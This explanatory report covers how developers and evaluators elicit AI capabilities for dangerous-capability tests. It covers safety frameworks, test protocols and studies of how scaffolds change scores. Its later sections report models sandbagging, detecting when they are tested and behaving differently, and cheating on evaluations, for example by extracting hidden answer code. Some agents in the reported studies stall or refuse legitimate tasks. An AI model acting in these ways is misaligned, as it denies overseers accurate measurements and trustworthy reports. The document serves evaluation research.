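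The Frontier Model Forum published its report on capability assessments a week after version 2 of OpenAI's framework. The report surveys practice across the field and does not bind the Forum's members. It says a valid result requires proper elicitation, consistent test protocols, suitable controls and an analysis that allows for statistical error. It also recommends enough resources for timely, thorough tests, and some separation between the people who assess a model and those who develop it. Separation matters because a development team under pressure to release a model has little reason to look for a scaffold that would delay the release.

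The Forum describes three kinds of assessment, and weak elicitation affects each differently.

A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new one is broadly weaker, the developer can stop there. The Forum advises developers to prompt the models consistently, so that the comparison is fair, and to distinguish carefully between refusals and inability. But a fair comparison can conflict with getting the best performance from each model. Suppose an older model and a new one both solve 20 of 50 tasks with the same simple scaffold, and a better scaffold raises the older model to 24 and the new one to 35. Testing both with only the simple scaffold would be consistent, but it would wrongly suggest that they pose similar risks.

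A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can supply one ability that experts think an attacker lacks, such as laboratory skill. If the model fails, the developer may conclude that the obstacle remains, but the reliability of that conclusion depends on how well the test elicited the model's abilities.

In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of the harmful project under safe conditions, some with the model and some without. This method relies less on experts' guesses about which obstacle matters. But the participants' skill with the model becomes part of the elicitation, so a group that uses the model badly will make it look less dangerous than it is.

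The Forum expects developers to combine these methods, but also accepts any other method that rigorously connects evidence to conclusions about safety. This flexibility lets developers improve their tests, but it also means outsiders have no minimum scaffold or budget to hold them to.

### Scores for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each company on each criterion and supported each score with quotations. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

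These totals cover everything from identifying risks to the role of the board, so they are a poor guide to elicitation alone. The scores for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers setting risk limits and turning them into measurable thresholds, are somewhat more relevant, and their median was 17%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have reached only 39%, the lowest such ceiling of the study's four parts. The ceiling was 75% in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that researchers are still developing, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its fixed buffer.

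According to the study, most companies use phrases like "as appropriate" for significant actions, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has kept its promise. OpenAI's "as needed" and Anthropic's "significant effort" in the passages on elicitation have the same weakness, because neither document provides a test for what would count as insufficient effort.

The researchers acknowledge that their scores reflect the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also think low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic earned first place with the policy it had before the 2026 rewrite.

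### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI strengthened its wording on elicitation in April 2025. The version 2 changelog lists more detail on elicitation as a key change. The May 2026 document added the six-monthly decision on updates.

Anthropic moved the other way on test methods and also loosened its promises about how it will respond to test results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of 14 May, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces this commitment to the first version, in which the company promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, for example while it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that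 if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

When a high score can stop a release, a company has a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly for the scaffold that would produce one. Weakening that consequence may make testers more candid, but it also makes their results less important.

OpenAI's promises may change again, because the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before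 any model reached that level. But it was still applying version 2 when its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

It appears to have published no successor by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's development and new "safety cases", structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case that relies on the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs strong elicitation as much as the old thresholds did.

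METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives examples of much more definite promises. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer, drawing on the Code and Californian law. The developer would run light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of further training and before giving the model new tools. One sample threshold applies to "an elicited AI model" with a 50% success rate on cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR does not claim that this template would reduce risk to an acceptable level.

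### Can a court enforce these promises?

California law makes developers' frameworks partly binding. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues report that developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

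The law may not cover OpenAI's promise to use the best available scaffolds, because OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework for compliance and the promise is in a different document. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI describes the two documents as jointly setting out its practices, but it is uncertain whether that would be enough to bring the promise under the law. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published a compliance plan in December 2025 that covers cyber attacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

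Anthropic had earlier proposed a federal law that would explicitly prohibit a developer from lying about following its framework. Such a law would deter false claims, but neither it nor SB 53 would give a company much reason to promise a particular scaffold or budget, because an exact promise is easier to break than a vague one. In the EU, a vague framework offers less protection because a signatory has accepted Appendix 3.2 regardless of what its own framework contains.

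## How is an elicitation experiment run?

Appendix 3.2 and the developers' frameworks mostly set out what testers should achieve and let them choose the method. UK AISI has a protocol for running the experiments, with a checklist of good practice. METR's guidelines cover the process from the first run to the final report, though METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by its own method when it published them in 2024. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, adds some specific numbers. It leaves tests of agents to other guides but notes that many of its practices also apply to those tests.

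### Tasks, baseline and split

Testers first write down what they want to measure and choose tasks that measure it. The tasks should vary in difficulty, because a set that every agent passes, or every agent fails, can't show whether a better scaffold helps. Testers also need a baseline, a simple agent whose score they can compare with the scores of later agents. UK AISI also has its researchers choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study.

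METR wants the model to have at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. If a new model is noticeably worse at these skills than older models, something is probably wrong with the setup. A team with several scaffolds or fine-tuned versions should use the one that scores highest.

Testers split the tasks into sets before they start tuning. NAAIMES recommends two to five tasks for trying things out by hand and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for development and 20–30% held out for the final score. No task may appear in more than one set, and the testers must not look at the held-out tasks while they tune. NAAIMES ranks tuning on the tasks that produce the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. A scaffold tuned to particular tasks will do better on those tasks than on new ones, so near-copies of one exercise belong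 in the same set.

### Reading transcripts and sorting failures

The testers run the baseline agent on the development tasks and read the transcripts, the full records of the runs. There are usually too many to read them all, so the testers choose a sample. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests picking runs that came close to a limit, runs with tool errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones are also worth checking.

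Dubois and colleagues had agents attempt each of the 40 hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark ten times, and the scores were unexpectedly low. In some transcripts the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words like "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models phrased them in many ways. The researchers then had an AI model grade each transcript, with one grade for agents that avoid the task without openly refusing. At first the grader sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading the transcript. The researchers advise checking such graders against human judgement.

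METR sorts the failures into three categories and treats each differently:

| Category | Example | On development tasks | On held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, unrelated to underlying ability | The scaffold cuts off the instructions | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, repair and continue, or count as a success |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the five most important types, or treat as spurious | Let the failure stand, unless the team treats it as spurious |
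| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt | Let the failure stand |

One sign of a spurious failure is that an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it. Another is that the model keeps erring in the same direction, for example by always assuming that tasks are easier than they are. The name "real" is a little misleading, because METR includes failures that a more sophisticated scaffold might prevent if building that scaffold would take a lot of work, though a well-funded attacker might do it.

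### Changing the setup and knowing when to stop

The testers then improve the setup, preferably one change at a time. If a team adds a web browser and doubles the token limit at once, it can't tell which change raised the score, and one may even have lowered it. But some changes only work in combination, so it makes sense to test likely pairs as well. For example, a longer run may be useless until the agent has somewhere to keep notes. NAAIMES asks testers to record what they changed, why, and what happened, including the settings they discarded. Researchers at UK AISI also report negative results, which saves colleagues from repeating the same experiments.

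METR's stopping rule requires a team to have dealt with every spurious failure on the development tasks. The team must also have addressed all the major types of failure, or the five biggest causes if new types keep emerging as it fixes the old ones. The score may still be rising at that point, so METR also has the team declare that it knows of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and doesn't expect another team to do much better. The team doesn't have to rule out a large gain that someone could find within a week by trying 100 strategies. This is a real gap, because a popular model will have far more than 100 people trying things. Ideally, METR would have a second team try to beat the score.

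The team now freezes the setup and runs it on the held-out tasks. METR allows an exception to the freeze for spurious failures, such as a server crash, because they provide no evidence about the model. The exception also gives the team some discretion, which a company might use to keep a score low. METR treats a significant drop in the total score after exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming. For every failed run, it also wants a written explanation that an outsider can check against the transcript.

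### A worked example

A hypothetical team has 104 exercises in which an agent must find a password hidden on a practice computer. It randomly assigns 4 to exploration, 75 to development and 25 to the held-out set. The team makes three changes to its baseline agent, one at a time, and keeps each because the development score rises. It runs only the baseline and the final version on the held-out exercises.

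| Setup | Development tasks solved (of 75) | Held-out tasks solved (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 (40%) | 10 (40%) |
| Agent can page through long outputs | 36 (48%) | – |
| Agent also keeps a file of notes | 39 (52%) | – |
| Agent also has a list of likely hiding places | 45 (60%) | 12 (48%) |

The scaffold raised the score by 20 percentage points on the development tasks and by 8 on the held-out ones. The team had compiled its list of hiding places from the development transcripts, and many of the held-out passwords were hidden elsewhere. Luck probably also widened the gap, because a team that keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that only appeared to help.

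The team should report 48% as its estimate of the agent's performance on new tasks, and 8 points as the gain from the scaffold. It should also report the 60%, labelled as a development score, so readers can see the gap. The 60% has some relevance to risk, because an attacker with a single target can tune a scaffold to that target, much as the team did. Unlike the team with its development tasks, though, the attacker would not know where the passwords were.

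When a gap like this suggests overfitting, METR recommends also testing an agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks, which here is the version without the list. If that version solved 14 held-out tasks, the list was hurting performance. The team would then have used the held-out results to choose between the two agents, which makes the better score slightly too high. In a test for dangerous capabilities, overestimating is safer than underestimating, provided the team discloses the error.

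A gain of 8 points is only two tasks, which chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 48% (12 of 25 tasks) is about 30% to 67%, so if the team's capability threshold were 60%, it could not conclude that the model was below it. Running each task ten times would reduce the luck in individual runs, but the team would need more held-out tasks to reduce the risk that the set happened to be unusually hard.

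### Why a capable model can score low

Some refusals are unrelated to ethics. METR lists models that wrongly claim they can't use the internet, do part of a task and suggest someone else finish it, or wait for an approval nobody will give. When an agent avoids the harmful part of a task without saying so, the result looks like a lack of skill. Using a helpful-only model removes most of this uncertainty, though NAAIMES acknowledges that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals. The training that makes a model helpful-only may also have changed its skills, so testers should compare the helpful-only and release versions on harmless tasks.

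Broken tools are often easy to spot in a transcript because they produce errors such as "command not found". A fault in the service that runs the model is harder to notice. For example, a provider may serve a compressed version of the model, or one that accepts less text, and the only symptom may be a lower score. NAAIMES recommends checking a few results against published ones before the main test.

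In long runs, the scaffold has to summarize the record of the run to fit the model's context limit, the most text the model can take in at once. METR treats summary length as a tradeoff because the right length differs between tasks. A downstream developer who cares about only one kind of task can choose the length that suits it, and may get better results than the provider's general-purpose test agent.

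Agents also stop early. Some decide that a hard task must contain a mistake and give up with most of their budget left. Others attempt an easier version of the task. Showing the agent its remaining budget can prevent some of these failures.

### When a model may be underperforming on purpose

All these problems leave traces that testers can look for. Sandbagging may leave none, because a model that hides a skill well can produce the same transcript as a model that lacks it. In that case, a low score is ambiguous even if every tool works and the model never refuses.

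Fine-tuning can resolve some of this ambiguity. Testers train the model on a small number of good solutions to similar tasks, never on solutions to the test tasks. If a few dozen examples sharply raise the score on held-out tasks, the model probably had most of the skill already, because so little training is unlikely to teach expertise. Testers can't conclude this after training on many thousands of examples, which may have taught the skill. Where the skill came from matters less for risk if an attacker could do the same training.

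A score that doesn't change is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the examples may have been poor, or the concealment may have survived the training. METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether testers can recover the full score without it. *The Elicitation Game* used models of this kind. METR does not require this check, and passing it would show only that the procedure works on concealment that researchers trained in. The procedure might work differently on sandbagging that arose in some other way.

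### Models that recognise tests

A model can only sandbag selectively if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that advanced models can already do this very reliably. Constantin (2026) reports similar findings by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

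OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) addresses the problem of models detecting when they are being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company wrote that each generation of its models detects tests better than the last. The strongest models detect inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behaviour. A new generation may therefore detect that a test environment is artificial even if the previous one did not.

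Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective raised the success rate substantially, while giving it an incorrect objective lowered the rate.

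Hsu and Arnesen measured whether agents respected warnings, which is a propensity, so their results aren't direct evidence about capability scores. The same mechanism could still affect those scores, because an agent that mistakes a hacking exercise for a test of restraint may hold back and score too low, even though it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

The effect of test awareness on real capability tests is still mostly a matter of suspicion. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report for those models, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than its predecessor and scored slightly lower on some biological tests. He worries about sandbagging, but a small drop could also be noise.

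Testers can at least remove obvious clues that a model is being tested. Researchers discovered only later that one benchmark's error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", according to Dubois and colleagues. NAAIMES asks testers to report whenever a model expresses awareness of being tested, and warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

### Which successes count?

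High scores can also mislead. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then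 had no data.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Counting a run that ends in cheating as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Testers should therefore choose a rule before they see the results, publish the scores under the other rules too, and where possible close the loophole and rerun the task. In a cyber test they should also describe the cheating, because breaking into a scoring system is a form of hacking.

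Cheating rates in tests by the startup Gray Swan ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A model's rate may be low because it recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. After peralice added one line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, its cheating rate in that environment fell from 34% to 7%.

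Even a little cheating can change the result of a small test. Suppose that in two of the 12 held-out successes in the password example, the agent found an answer file that someone had forgotten to delete. Without those two successes, the scaffold's score is 10 out of 25, the same as the baseline. The team would have to delete the file and rerun those two tasks to find out whether the agent can solve them without it.

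## How much does the scaffold change the result?

Researchers isolate a scaffold's effect by keeping the model and tasks fixed and changing only the software around the model. In several experiments from 2026 that did this, scores differed by less than one to more than 60 percentage points, and some scaffolds lowered the score.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, scores AI models on how few actions they need compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games.

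OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction.

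OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Suppose the model works out on move 12 that a blue tile opens a door. On move 13 it can see that it stepped on the tile, but unless it made a note, it has to work out again why that was useful. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

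That was a developer's account of its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way at every reasoning setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize gives no confidence intervals, but six gaps of more than 35 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The most surprising gain is in the last row. If the model does no hidden reasoning at that setting, there is none to preserve, so most of the gain must come from keeping the earlier conversation. The better harness also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

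Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits making this mistake itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare providers because it gives every model the same minimal interface. A dangerous capability test has a different purpose. TNW points out that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use. Downstream builders will therefore have access to them, and a signatory that tested Astra only on something like the Standard harness would struggle to show that its test matched the expected use context.

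Scaffolds built by outsiders may raise a model's score as much as the provider's own. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the Strands Agents toolkit, claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with an open-source harness, against 30.16% on the leaderboard. A harness that lets the model run code also changes what the test measures. When ARC Prize let Astra run programs, the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

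### Three scaffolds on everyday questions

Long games depend heavily on memory, so ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested more ordinary tasks. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace planned to run five models on 139 questions, using three scaffolds and repeating each combination three times. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

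The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple agent loop like the one that added up the shop's sales. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plays a planner, an actor, and a rater that checks the answer and can send it back. In the third, the model writes a full plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the share of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, calculated from Starace's counts. It excludes runs spoiled by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

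| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus has the widest gap, at 28 points. If the spoiled runs count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 22). The true figure may lie between the two, because the fault occurred in runs that fetched web pages, and the questions in those runs may have been harder than average.

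A more serious problem, which Starace acknowledges, is that ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser where they had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and they differ by about 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. Much of Opus's 28-point gap could therefore come from the tools and not from the way the scaffold organises the work.

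Every model also ran with reasoning switched off. A model that can reason at length may do some of its own planning, so the planning scaffolds might help less in normal use.

### Which parts of a scaffold matter?

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent improve a coding agent's scaffold over ten rounds. The model was always GPT-5.4, and the 89 tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The first scaffold offered only a command line. To test the new parts separately, the researchers added each one alone to the first scaffold.

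| Scaffold | What the new part does | All 89 tasks | Hardest 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | – | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With memory | Supplies twelve lessons from earlier runs | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With new tools | Shows hints from nearby files with each command | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With middleware | Makes the agent check its work before it finishes | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With a new system prompt | Gives 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | 46.7% |
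| With all four | – | 77.0% | 53.3% |

Middleware is code that sits between the model and its tools and can intervene during a run. The system prompt is the standing instruction the model receives before the task.

The three helpful parts add a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the complete scaffold adds only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the memory, the middleware and the prompt, which all push the agent to check its work and so use up turns on repeated checks.

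The ranking of the parts is less certain than the table suggests. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the gain from middleware and the loss from the system prompt each amount to about two tasks. The agent also improved the scaffold on the same 89 tasks that produced the final scores, which is the mistake NAAIMES warns against, so the twelve lessons may suit those tasks better than others.

The scaffold kept some of its advantage with models that nobody had tuned it for. It added 10.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But these runs used the same tasks, so they don't show whether the scaffold would help on other problems.

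*Harness Engineering* contains no benchmark runs of its own and relies on this experiment for its evidence about components. It had independently concluded from the source code of eleven agents that tools, middleware and memory matter most. It gives the evolved scaffold's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, as 71.9%, but Lin and colleagues report 75.6%.

### When a command line is almost enough

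The SWE-bench Verified result is a good argument against elaborate scaffolds. The agent had not tuned its scaffold on this benchmark, and it scored 75.2% with only a command line. With all the added parts, it solved two more of the 500 tasks, although it used 12% fewer tokens.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the bare command line also came close to Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, which scored 71.9%. The command line beat two other human-designed agents, Terminus-2 at 62.9% and OpenCode at 47.2%. A tester who picked OpenCode because it is a popular, mature product would have scored GPT-5.4 more than 20 points lower than it scores with the command line alone.

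According to *Harness Engineering*, the reported results on SWE-bench Verified for Mini-SWE-Agent, a coding agent of roughly 100 lines, are in the same range as those for systems a thousand times its size. Developers reported these results themselves, using different models on different dates, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

Coding agents may need so little scaffolding because a command line already provides most of what an elaborate scaffold would add. The agent can search files, run tests, and save notes to disk. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness can keep notes but has nothing comparable to file search or tests.

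### Scaffolds that strong models build for weaker ones

Someone who wants to misuse a model may not need engineers to build a scaffold, because another AI model might do it. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested this on four harmless benchmarks, with 3,900 questions in total about what people in a story believe, want or know. A "builder" model saw 5% of the questions with their answers and wrote a scaffold for a weaker model, which then took the full test.

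Of the 72 runs, 57 produced scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 48.8% without a scaffold and averaged 76.3% with one, and the best run reached 91.2%. Every scaffold raised the score, and repeat runs with the same builder typically varied by about 4 points. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, so adding a scaffold to GPT-5.4-mini improved the score more, on average, than switching to the larger model.

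The ability of the model that built the scaffold mattered a great deal. Scaffolds built by GPT-5.5 averaged 87.5%, while those built by Grok 0.1 averaged 56.3%. GPT-5.4-mini gained about 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it had written for itself. Builders that more often checked their work against the sample did no better, but Opus 4.7 built better scaffolds when it reasoned for longer.

The builders often wrote ordinary programs that answered questions directly, so much of the gain did not come from better thinking by the weak model. Scaffolds that answered more questions this way tended to score higher. In one run, code answered essentially all 3,900 questions and scored 87.9%, so that score is almost no evidence of what GPT-5.4-mini can do.

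A scaffold that contains the solution complicates the idea of eliciting a model's capability, because the score partly measures the skill of whoever wrote the scaffold. An attacker wouldn't care where the skill came from, but a provider deciding whether to restrict the weak model should, because restricting it achieves little if the attacker already has the scaffold's code or has access to the stronger model that wrote it.

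### Scaffolds that lower the score

The other 15 runs produced scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% without one. The average rose to 87.1% with the scaffolds, but almost all the gain came from a single benchmark. Each of 20 comparisons tested one builder's scaffold against the plain model on one benchmark, and the scaffold lowered the score in 9 of them. The losses were mostly on tasks where the model was already strong, and Qian and colleagues suggest that extra rules and prompts interfered with answers it would have got right.

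Haiku had a similar problem on GAIA, where it answered 46% of the easier questions correctly in the simple loop but only 23% when it had to write a full plan first. A weak model may write a poor plan and then follow it.

Scaffolds can also damage the question itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models answering directly and through three scaffolds. It scored 60,112 answers on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scaffolds as equivalent. A "map-reduce" scaffold lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

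Map-reduce splits a task into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model, and combines the results. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered a different question from the one on the test. The effect of map-reduce also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

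These benchmarks mostly measure propensities, so their numbers don't apply to capability tests, but the same fault could occur in those tests. If a scaffold splits a cyber exercise among several agents and fails to pass on a password that one of them has found, the others will seem less capable than they are.

### Do the effects shrink as models improve?

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This held for the three Claude models on the easier GAIA questions, where the gaps between scaffolds were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus once the spoiled runs were removed. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Starace rejects the prediction. But the differences in tools affect this conclusion too. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the strongest Claude model's score on the harder questions changed the least.

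Coding results suggest that scaffolds make less difference to newer models. Starace cites research by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, a better scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on the same benchmark by 0.4 points. The two studies changed different things, so the comparison is only suggestive, but newer models may be able to do unaided what earlier models needed a scaffold to do.

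On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the stronger model gained more from a change of harness. Astra is much stronger than Sol, and its best score rose by 37 points between harnesses, while OpenAI's changes raised Sol's by 25 points on the public games.

How much a better scaffold helps probably depends more on what the simpler one lacks than on the model's general strength. A strong model can make up for a missing plan by planning, but it can't recover information that the harness has deleted. The gain also depends on the starting score. Qian and colleagues found the largest gains where the plain model scored lowest, though this is partly because a model that starts at 98% can gain at most 2 points.

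If this is right, a provider can't assume that its next model will need less elicitation. Better models take on longer tasks, which give the harness more chances to lose something important.

### What carries over to dangerous capabilities?

Most of this evidence comes from harmless puzzles, assistant questions, coding jobs and stories. None of the controlled comparisons measured skill at attacking networks or making weapons, so their effect sizes can't be used as estimates for tests of those skills. For example, Opus's 28-point gain on GAIA doesn't justify adding 28 points to a cyber score.

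The causes of scaffold effects are more likely to carry over to dangerous capability tests. Forgetting what it learned about a network hampers an agent much as forgetting the rules of a game does. Terminal-Bench tasks and cyber exercises both involve long sequences of commands, so a simple command-line agent is a sensible baseline for a cyber test. A scaffold has fewer ways to affect the result of a biology test in which the model only answers written questions, though access to search or analysis tools could change that.

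According to TNW's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Booz Allen's report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranked Claude Sonnet 5 only 15th of 18 models for cyber attacks. With an attack harness, the same model rivalled Anthropic's Mythos, which had scored 67 points higher. This is a consultancy's account of its own tests, so it is better evidence that the harness matters than of how much it matters.

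The easiest precaution for a provider is to run at least one alternative scaffold, as Starace recommends, and see whether the score changes. The provider could reasonably compare a bare command line with the setup it uses in its own products. If the two scores are far apart, the team knows that its result depends heavily on the scaffold and that a third scaffold might produce an even higher score.

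The team should also look at the score on the hardest tasks, not only the overall score, because a dangerous capability may depend on those tasks. In the component experiment, the complete scaffold had the best overall score but solved 53% of the hardest tasks, while the same model with only the memory added solved 63%.

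## How much do longer reasoning and repeated attempts add?

After choosing a scaffold, a tester must decide how long each run may last and how many runs the model gets. In a longer run, the model can build on what it has found and correct its mistakes. A new run loses that progress, but it also drops any bad idea the model was stuck on. Several runs help only if a verifier can pick out one that worked. The verifier can be a program that checks the answer, or a person or model that judges it.

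### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Testers report repeated attempts as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

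A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt looks weak in a test that allows one attempt. With twelve attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. With fifty, it is about 92%.

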